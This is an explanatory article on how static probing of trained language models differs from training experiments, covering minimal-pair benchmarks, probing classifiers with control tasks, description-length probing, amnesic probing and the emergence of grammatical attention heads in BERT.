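# Static probing and probing through training: what tests of a finished model show, and what only training experiments can show

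## What is the difference between testing a trained model and testing what can be learned?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, an optimisation procedure uses data to adjust the weights step by step so that the network predicts better. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, so researchers have to use experiments to find out what a network has learned, and they can do this in two ways. In static probing, they test a finished network without changing its weights. In a learnability experiment, also called probing through training, they train networks under controlled conditions and measure what the networks learn. Both methods often use the same test, which is one reason people confuse their results.

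### The basic vocabulary

Most of this research concerns language models, networks that assign a probability to any string of text, usually by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. A network's *architecture* is its design, apart from the particular weights it gets from training. The architecture GPT-2 Small, for example, is a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) with 124 million weights to set. *Pretraining* is the long first phase of training, on a large general corpus. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, pretrained GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens of web text, roughly as much language as a child encounters by age thirteen. Meta pretrained its Llama-3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens.

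A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in a training run. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled fifty pretraining runs covering five model sizes, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia, to judge whether one sentence implies another.

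*Inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to favour some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) explains it with an invented word. Someone points at a blue triangle and calls it a *blick*. One learner concludes that *blick* means "triangle" and another that it means "blue object", though both meanings fit the example. English questions can be ambiguous in the same way. Turning "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" fits both a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. The two rules give different results only for sentences like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The researchers kept questions formed from such sentences out of the training set so that the networks' answers would reveal the networks' bias.

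For grammar, the standard test item is the *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. The example comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an English benchmark of 67 sets of pairs, called paradigms, with 1,000 pairs in each. The majority vote of human judges matched the benchmark's labels 96.4% of the time. A model's overall score can hide failure on a particular paradigm. The largest Llama-3 model that Renduchintala and Bhatia tested scored 84.16% overall but 49.9%, about chance, on one paradigm about forming questions out of a clause that serves as a subject.

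Minimal pairs test behaviour, but static probing can also examine a network's internals. Researchers typically do this with a *probing classifier*, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's internal activations. The method is still static because only the classifier is trained, not the network. It needs controls because the classifier may learn the property on its own.

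### The distinction in symbols

Some ad hoc notation helps. Let *A* be an architecture, *D* a training dataset and *s* a seed. Let *T* be the training recipe, meaning the optimiser, its settings and the number of steps. Training then turns these ingredients into a model:

*f = T(A, D, s)*

Let *M* be a measurement, for example the share of a paradigm's 1,000 pairs that a model passes. Static probing reports *M(f)* for one *f*. A learnability experiment estimates how often training produces a model that reaches some threshold *τ*:

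*p(A, D) = Pr over s of [ M(T(A, D, s)) ≥ τ ]*

The experimenter trains *n* models with different seeds, counts the *k* that reach *τ*, and takes *k/n* as the estimate. The experimenter then changes *D* or *A* and repeats the process.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, measured almost exactly this quantity. They trained small networks on a single example, which mapped *l* copies of the symbol *a* to *l* copies of *b*, and then tested them on other lengths. A network that had learned to count would output one *b* for each *a*, while one that had memorised would output *l* copies of *b* whatever the input. They credited a network with a rule only if its outputs matched that rule on every test string, and they ran each condition with 100 seeds. With *l* = 40, all 100 LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) counted, while more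 than 97% of the transformers memorised. *D* was the same for both, so the difference in results comes from *A*.

Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) distinguishes a "model", one specific setting of the weights, from a "learning approach", the whole setup that generates such models. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) contrasts an "artifact" with a "procedure". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset, which comes close to *T(A, D, s)*. It also borrows two terms from older sciences: "idiographic" for research that describes a single case, and "nomothetic" for research that looks for generalisations about a population.

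It is easy to mistake a result about trained models for a result about the learning approach that produced them. Reimers and Gurevych showed this by comparing an approach with itself. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, they trained 100,000 models that differed only in their random numbers, paired them off and ran an ordinary significance test on the scores. A sound comparison of approaches should find a difference in at most 5% of pairs, but theirs found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. The test correctly detected differences between particular models, but those differences could not show which approach was better, because all the models came from the same approach.

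Sellam and colleagues summarise a procedure by the average score over seeds rather than by the share of runs above a threshold. Procedures with the same average can have different shares of runs above the threshold. An average of 60% may mean that every run scored 60%, or that half the runs scored 20% and the other half 100%, and the difference matters to someone asking whether an architecture can learn a rule. Both summaries pool over *s*, which is a choice. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that pooling treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise.

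### What one success or one failure proves

If a single model reaches the threshold, then at least one combination of architecture, data and seed suffices, and the property is learnable from some data. This holds even for a downloaded model whose training data has not been released, although we then don't know what data sufficed. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, call such a result a proof of concept (applying it to children takes further assumptions). If the model can pass the test by a shortcut, its success proves only that the shortcut is learnable. One success also gives almost no information about how reliably training produces the property.

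A single failure proves much less. It shows that one combination of *A*, *D* and *s* fell short under one recipe, and any of these may be the cause. The seed alone can cause a failure. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small output layer. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. A study that trained only one model might have reported either extreme. In McCoy and colleagues' question-formation experiments, which trained networks from scratch, one architecture's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 depending on the seed.

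Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice tasks was largely stable across their fifty runs. The two outliers were both models of the largest size, and their training error had spiked suddenly. Even so, models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers. A single run seems a fair guide to how a model performs on material like its training data. It seems a poor guide to how a model will handle cases that the data left open, which are the cases that questions about grammar tend to concern.

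More runs make it less likely that a result is due to luck. If all *n* independent runs fail, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That bound is 45% for five runs, which rules out little, and 3% for 100 runs.

But the bound applies only to the conditions tried. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's counting task, none of the 100 basic LSTMs learned to count when the single training example had length 10. Someone who stopped there could have reported, with strong statistical support, that the architecture does not learn counting from one example. Yet with the same architecture, 7% of the seeds counted when the example had length 20, and 97% did at length 30. Failed training runs cannot prove that an architecture is unable to learn something unless a mathematical argument rules out all the data and training recipes that nobody has tried.

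### A worked example

Suppose a published checkpoint passes 40% of 1,000 minimal pairs for some grammatical pattern. A team then adds sentences with that pattern to the training data and trains the same architecture with five different seeds. The new models score between 70% and 80%.

The 40% score shows that this checkpoint gives the wrong sentence the higher probability more often than not on these pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the shortfall from 50% is real. The score is also weak evidence that something in the wrong sentences systematically raises their probability. It does not establish that transformers, or even models with this architecture, cannot learn the pattern.

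If 70% counts as learning, the five new runs refute that last claim. They also indicate some reliability, since five successes out of five put the success rate above 55% with 95% confidence. They do not yet establish that a lack of suitable data caused the original failure. The published checkpoint is one run with one seed, and the team may have trained the new runs for longer or with other settings. To isolate the effect of the data, the team must also train on the *original* data with the same recipe and the same five seeds. The table gives two possible outcomes.

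| Seed | Altered data | Original data, outcome 1 | Original data, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 38% | 69% |
| 2 | 73% | 44% | 74% |
| 3 | 75% | 41% | 40% |
| 4 | 77% | 39% | 76% |
| 5 | 80% | 43% | 78% |
| Average | 75% | 41% | 67.4% |

In outcome 1, altering the data raises every score by at least 29 points, and the data explanation stands. In outcome 2, it makes almost no difference for four of the five seeds, so the original data were good enough most of the time, and the published checkpoint probably came from an unlucky run like seed 3's. Both outcomes include the same score of 40% and the same five scores between 70% and 80%.

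Sellam and colleagues call this row-by-row comparison a paired design. In their version, each changed model has an unchanged partner that starts from the same checkpoint; here, the models in each pair share initial weights instead. A run with the same amount of *irrelevant* new text is also a useful control, since any change to the corpus might have helped. Renduchintala and Bhatia included one in a real experiment of this kind. Replacing 1% of the corpus with text that contained the target pattern raised GPT-2 Small's score on a paradigm about the word *only* from 20.9% to 69.4%. With 1% untargeted synthetic text instead, the score was 17.0%.

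### Trained models and architectures

Static probing of published models usually has no such control column, because the researchers did not train the models. Belinkov (2021) therefore concludes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that probing results hold for existing trained models and not for architectures in general. Different models tend to be trained on different data, so comparing them mixes the effects of architecture and data. Ideally, Belinkov writes, researchers would train different architectures on the same dataset (changing *A* while *D* stays fixed), or the same architecture on different datasets (changing *D* while *A* stays fixed). Belinkov cited only one study that had varied the data, and noted that more were lacking.

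Belinkov credits the point to earlier work, including *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), whose own comparison illustrates the difficulty. Liu and colleagues probed six public models on a battery of linguistic tasks. BERT's smaller version averaged 84.1, and an early OpenAI transformer with the same number of layers averaged 75.0. The nine-point gap could come from any mixture of three differences. BERT uses the words on both sides of a position, while OpenAI's model used only those to the left. BERT had also trained on about four times as much text, and OpenAI's model had seen only lowercase text, which makes names harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation. Three other models in the set, two LSTMs and one transformer, had all trained on the same news corpus, and their averages lay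 within one point of each other. This is closer to the comparison Belinkov wants, but it still has only one trained model per design. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their study and left the systematic comparison of architectures and training regimes to future work.

Studying successive checkpoints falls between the two methods. Each measurement *M(f*ₜ*)* of a checkpoint *f*ₜ is ordinary static probing, but a series of them also shows the order and timing in which abilities appear. Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI needs that information. They distinguish following training step by step from varying its conditions across runs. The first observes training without changing it. If a score jumps at step 1,000, the curve shows when the jump happened but not whether different data would have prevented it. A collection of runs with several seeds is partly a learnability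 experiment, because the seed *s* varies. The fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues support estimates of how often a model of a given size acquires something from the Pile, the collection of English documents on which all of them trained. Making such estimates for any other training data *D* requires training new models.

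## What can a probe on a fixed model establish?

A high score from a probing classifier, or probe, shows that a model's activations carry enough information to predict a property. Researchers need further controls to show that the model, rather than the probe, did most of the computation, and a different kind of experiment to show that the model relies on the property.

### How a probing experiment works

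Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech. They froze ELMo's weights so that nothing later in the experiment could change them. Then they ran about 40,000 sentences through the model and recorded each word's activations at a chosen layer as a list of 1,024 numbers. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which annotators had marked every word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Hewitt and Liang trained classifiers to predict each word's tag from its numbers. The simplest, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each tag and picks the tag with the largest sum. It tagged 97.2% of the words in new sentences correctly.

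Belinkov points out that such a score depends on the probe and its training examples as well as on the model and its training data. The measurement *M* therefore includes a second learner, the probe. ELMo's activations may already separate words by part of speech, so that the probe has little to learn. Or the activations may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from 950,000 labelled words that *the* is a determiner and *of* is a preposition. Hewitt and Liang note that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

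One common control is to repeat the experiment on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors, which carry no information about context, through an LSTM that nobody had trained. A linear probe still reached 96.3%, against 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. The 96.6% is therefore weak evidence that training put anything about parts of speech into the second layer. (The baseline is not entirely untrained, since the word vectors came from the trained ELMo.)

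### Control tasks and selectivity

To gauge how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang introduced the *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so that every *cat* might count as tag 17. No grammatical property predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise one for each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are three of the results for ELMo's first layer:

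| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate and the least selective. It tags one more word in 1,000 correctly than the linear probe, but it also reproduces 928 of every 1,000 random tags, compared with 712 for the linear probe. A probe that can memorise so many random tags might have memorised many of the real ones too. The linear probe's 97.2% accuracy is therefore better evidence about ELMo, although the linear probe also memorised many tags. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not improve selectivity.

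Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Probes on the second layer were barely more accurate than probes on the random network, but a linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the random network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so that a probe there has to rely on something closer to part of speech itself.

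Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the best learner for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor stand-in for a linguistic one. A control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real English *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Activations also carry each word's identity, which determines its random tag, so the model can help with the control task too, even though the method assumes that activations cannot contain the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by that measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

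Selectivity remains a standard control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That seems too strong, because random tags for words guard against only one shortcut, and other shortcuts need different controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when the researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

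### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts the tags, but not how hard it was for the probe to learn them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the tags, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. The number of bits she needs is the *description length*. It is small when the activations are well organised by tag, because a probe then learns to predict the tags quickly.

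In one version, the *online code*, Alice sends *n* tags in blocks that end at positions *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₛ = *n*. For the first block there is no probe yet, so each tag costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible tags. After each block, Alice and Bob train identical probes on everything sent so far and use them to encode the next block. The total is

*L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(tags in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)*

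where the sum runs over every block after the first, and *pᵢ* is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* examples. With 45 tags, each tag in the first block costs about 5.5 bits. Later on, a tag costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, and 0.015 bits if the probe gave it 99%. A probe that needs most of the data before it predicts well will therefore have a long code, even if its final accuracy is high.

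At ELMo's embedding layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases, while description length never did. Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly. In another experiment, randomising the weights above the embedding layer lowered the first layer's accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7% but increased description length by 53%.

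Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the probe's seed could reverse which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but it did not change which had the shorter code. However, only the probe's seed varied. ELMo was a single model from one training run, so we can't infer from this stability what a second ELMo would contain.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

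A property can be easy to read from a model's activations without affecting anything the model does. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers remove or alter it and watch the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to predict a property and deleted the directions in the activations that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes trained on what remained, until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

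Deleting any directions may harm the model, so they also tried deleting the same number of random ones. As a second check, they supplied the missing labels explicitly and retrained the output layer to see whether this repaired the damage.

BERT seems to use broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, to predict words. A linear probe identified them with 92.3% accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues deleted this information, word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletion left it at 89.7%. Supplying the part-of-speech labels fully restored word prediction accuracy. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing. But BERT's final step evidently didn't use this information, because deleting it left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% instead of 94.0%.

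Across all six properties the researchers studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six points are too few to estimate a correlation well, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence, but it covers only one layer and one task. In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's pretraining, deleting phrase beginnings reduced performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for random deletion. Deletions in the middle layers did more harm, which suggests that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier. The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers sometimes recovered some of the deleted information.

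Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and cast doubt on some of the *positive* results. For detailed parts of speech, the original procedure needed 765 deletions, which lowered word-prediction accuracy to 14.6%. But 765 random deletions lowered it to 4.9%, so the fall was no evidence that BERT used the property. A newer procedure, mean projection, makes one deletion per tag. With 45 deletions aimed at parts of speech, accuracy fell to 65.4%, while 45 random ones left it at 93.9%. BERT does seem to use detailed parts of speech, but the original procedure deleted too much to show it reliably. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test, but excessive deletion cannot explain that result because the deletion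 did not lower accuracy.

### Properties that the training task did not require

Tests of use alter a finished model, but *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) altered the training data. It tested whether a probe would still find the tense of the main verb in a model whose task gave it no reason to track it. In the main task, the model had to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Other researchers had already probed models trained on this task for properties such as tense, and a growing number of studies were using probes to work out what information models rely on.

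They started with 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied in this set, it could not help a model choose between answers. They built a second set in which every subject was singular and a third in which every object was singular. For comparison, they drew ordinary samples of the same sizes from the full collection. They trained four architectures on each set: one that adds up word vectors and three kinds of LSTM. They then froze the models and probed them with separate sentences. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so memorising words could not explain a high score.

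These are the probe's scores for the LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence (guessing would score 50%):

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across the four architectures and three properties, holding the property constant in training never lowered the probe's score by more than 2.7 points. The models trained on the restricted sets did about as well as the others, or better, on main-task test pairs that also held the property constant, which supports the assumption that they did not need the property.

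Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the models started with, which other researchers had pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the averaging LSTM's tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4% with the full training set. Someone who probed only the original model would have attributed the word vectors' contribution to the main task. But the pretrained vectors don't explain everything, because even with random vectors, the LSTMs trained on the past-tense pairs and on ordinary pairs had similar tense scores (63.1% and 63.8%), both above chance.

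Ravichander and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task that avoided the complications of English. The models had to decide whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had a *c* at a random later position, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, although less well when the network was small. Networks with spare capacity seem to encode features of their input that they don't need.

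The models in these experiments were small by later standards and included no transformers. The software that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time, so the restricted set probably included some sentences in other tenses. The artificial task doesn't have that problem, and it gave the same kind of result.

The comparison depended on training. Someone with only the ordinary model would have seen the probe predict tense with 82.9% accuracy, but could not have known whether the main task contributed to that result. A control task would not have settled this, because it tests what the probe can do without varying the model's training. Ravichander and colleagues answered the question by changing *D* while holding *A* fixed, then applying the same probe to both models.

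### Facts that models encode but do not state

Probes provide stronger evidence when the claim is about particular trained models and requires only that some information be present. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether models encode more facts than they express. It studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors.

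For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. They then defined knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks these answers. The method gets credit for each pair of one correct and one incorrect answer in which it scores the correct one higher. Three of their four scoring methods used the model's output probabilities. The best of these was to ask the model whether a proposed answer was true and take the probability of "True". The fourth was a linear probe on the model's activations, trained on separate questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

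One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. The example lists two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" method in five, and the probe in all eight.

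The probe scored higher than the best output-based method for every model and every type of question. Its average score was 40% higher in relative terms, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

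The probe was trained on labelled answers and the other methods were not, so part of the gap may come from that extra help. But Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the test questions out of the probe's training data. The probe could learn what correctness looks like in the activations, but the information about who makes the Volvo B58 had to come from the model.

The choice of baseline matters as much in current work as it did for ELMo. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models of similar size for three features of a user's request, such as whether it calls for outside information. Linear probes got all three right for 92.5–94.8% of requests, far more often than the models did when asked, but classifiers given only the text reached 83–86%. On requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 58–62% and the text classifiers to 36–39%. The activations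 therefore seem to contain more than surface cues, but much of the probes' initial accuracy could be reached from the text alone. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose tools.

### Why a better probe cannot separate architecture, data and seed

The gap between what a model encodes and what it expresses was four times as large for Gemma as for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training data, training methods or architecture may be responsible, but we cannot tell which from their measurements. Even a perfect probe would leave this open, because it would still measure *M(f)* for one set of weights, and those weights are compatible with many claims about what another architecture, dataset or seed would have produced. For example, the tense score of about 83% was compatible both with data in which tense might help and with data in which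 it could not.

A random-weight baseline adds an untrained network for comparison, so it can show that training made a difference. Probes on successive checkpoints can show when that difference appeared, but neither method shows which part of the training data was responsible.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) formally defines how much a model's learning from its data contributes to probe accuracy. The contribution is the difference between probe accuracy on the model trained on the real data and probe accuracy on a model trained on data that follow different rules, with the probe's task unchanged. Measuring this difference directly requires training a second model.

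Jin and Rinard found a way around this in an artificial setting. They trained a transformer on a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid, together with the grid's state at the start and end of each program. Then they probed for the robot's position and direction at the steps in between. They also probed the same model for the positions and directions the robot would have if the meanings of "turn left", "turn right" and "move" were switched around. The training text doesn't favour one assignment of meanings over another, so a model trained on the switched language should behave as a mirror image of the first. Jin and Rinard could therefore use a second probe instead of a second model.

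The probe did better with the true meanings, so at least part of its accuracy came from what the transformer had learned from its data. Subtracting the second score also reversed a ranking. With the most powerful probe, raw accuracy was higher for steps at which no training program had ended (58%) than for steps at which some had (51%). After the subtraction, 7 points remained for the first group of steps and 15 for the other.

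The symmetry came from the design of the robot's language, and the probe could not have supplied it. English has no comparable symmetry for most properties of interest. Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where *dog* was an adverb, and acknowledge that for properties like part of speech there may be no alternative rules to compare. To learn what English training data contributed to such a property, researchers have to change the data and train again.

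## What does following a model through training add?

To find out where a property of a model comes from, researchers can change the training data, follow a training run from checkpoint to checkpoint, or interfere with the run and see what changes. One example involves parts of BERT that seem to track grammar.

### Grammatical heads in finished models

A transformer such as BERT combines information from different words through *attention heads*. For each word, a head assigns a weight to every word in the text, and these weights add up to 1. The head then mixes the words' information in proportion to their weights. BERT's smaller version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

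Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether individual heads follow grammatical relations. They took the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction and checked it against the grammatical annotation of the Penn Treebank. One head linked direct objects to their verbs (*nests* to *builds* in "builds ugly nests") with 86.8% accuracy. The best simple rule, which always picks the word two places to the left, was right 40.0% of the time. Another head linked determiners such as *the* to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for the best rule. But some heads barely beat such rules, and no single head did well on grammar as a whole. BERT was not given grammatical labels, so these *grammatical heads* must have developed while it learned to predict words.

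That observation doesn't show that BERT needs the heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing this, but in models that translate from English. The part of each model that processes the English sentence had 48 heads. Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate that could shut it off, then trained the finished model further with a penalty on open gates, so that the heads it could most easily do without would shut off first. One English–Russian model lost 38 of the 48 heads, and its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15 points. Heads that tracked grammatical relations or neighbouring words stayed open longest. These heads seem to matter for translation, but the result may not carry over to BERT. The model could also adjust its other weights as heads shut off, so the test shows which heads were hardest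 to replace.

If grammatical heads underlie grammatical ability, models with stronger heads might be expected to have better grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for this in the 25 MultiBERTs, which are reproductions of BERT with different seeds. For each grammatical relation they picked the model's best head, and they scored the model by the share of words that these heads linked to the right partner. This head score had no significant correlation with the BLiMP score. Nor did it correlate with the *loss*, a measure of the model's error in predicting hidden words. (The paper gives R² values of −317 and −2,821. A fitted line's R² normally lies between 0 and 1, so something is wrong with these figures, and the claim rests on the scatter plots.)

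The missing correlation is weak evidence that the heads don't matter for grammar, because ordinary training gives every BERT some version of them. If the heads only have to reach a certain level, small differences above that level won't affect the model's grammar.

### The same heads during training

Chen and colleagues then trained BERT themselves with three seeds and measured it at many checkpoints. In all three runs the head score jumped about 20,000 steps into training, and the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The BLiMP score jumped just after the head score had levelled off. To date a jump in a measure *f*, they looked for the step *t* at which its curve bends upwards most sharply, comparing the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ:

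*t\* = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]*

Accuracy can make steady progress look sudden, because an answer counts as wrong until it crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous measures, such as the amount of attention on the correct word, and still found the jumps. Five of the MultiBERTs have saved checkpoints, which fit the same pattern but are too far apart in training to show which jump came first.

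The structure appears just before the ability it might explain, which is better evidence for the heads' role than anything in the finished models. But something else that develops around step 20,000 could have caused both jumps.

### Suppressing and promoting the heads

To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues changed what the model was trained to minimise. A parser first marked the grammatical relations in the Wikipedia part of the training text. They then added a term to the loss:

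*L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j)*

*L₀* is BERT's ordinary loss, and the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically related words *i* and *j*. The quantity *γ(i, j)* is the largest weight that any head in any layer gives to *j* when processing *i*, plus the largest weight in the other direction. When *λ* is positive, training penalises attention between related words and so suppresses grammatical heads. When *λ* is negative, it rewards such attention and promotes the heads. The table shows averages over three seeds:

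| Training | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 75% | 1.55 |
| Heads suppressed throughout | 67% | 62% | 1.76 |
| Heads promoted throughout | 74% | 77% | 2.17 |
| Heads suppressed for 3,000 steps | 75% | 76% | 1.55 |

With suppression throughout training, neither the head score nor the BLiMP score made its usual jump, and grammar stayed poor. With promotion, both jumps came earlier. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary for grammatical capabilities, which seems too strong. The suppressed models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues themselves note that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of these abilities. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only three seeds per condition and the standard errors for the suppressed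 and ordinary models ranged from 2 to 5 percentage points.

Promoting attention to grammar did not make the models better overall. The promoted models had the highest loss and did worst when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them for a set of other language tasks. Briefly suppressing this attention at the start of training slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps (1.75 instead of 1.77), but the advantage was gone by 300,000 steps.

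The timing of the suppression also mattered. At around step 6,000, the suppressed models began to improve in another way, apparently by using more distant context. If Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before that point, the grammatical heads formed normally or even earlier than usual. If they kept it much longer, the jump in the head score shrank and eventually disappeared, even though training had returned to the ordinary loss. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the change around step 6,000 produced the worst models. If a finished model had weak heads, testing it would not show that something had blocked them in the first few thousand steps.

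### Does the penalty disturb anything else?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention meant for one structure may affect others. But they argue that their penalty is aimed narrowly at grammatical relations, and they point out that the jump in BLiMP score followed the jump in the head score even when they shifted the timing of the head-score jump. They therefore attribute the effect to the heads or to something closely associated with them.

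A high loss alone does not explain the suppressed models' poor grammar. Their loss was higher than that of ordinary models, which could mean that the penalty made them worse at everything, but the promoted models had an even higher loss and their grammar was fine.

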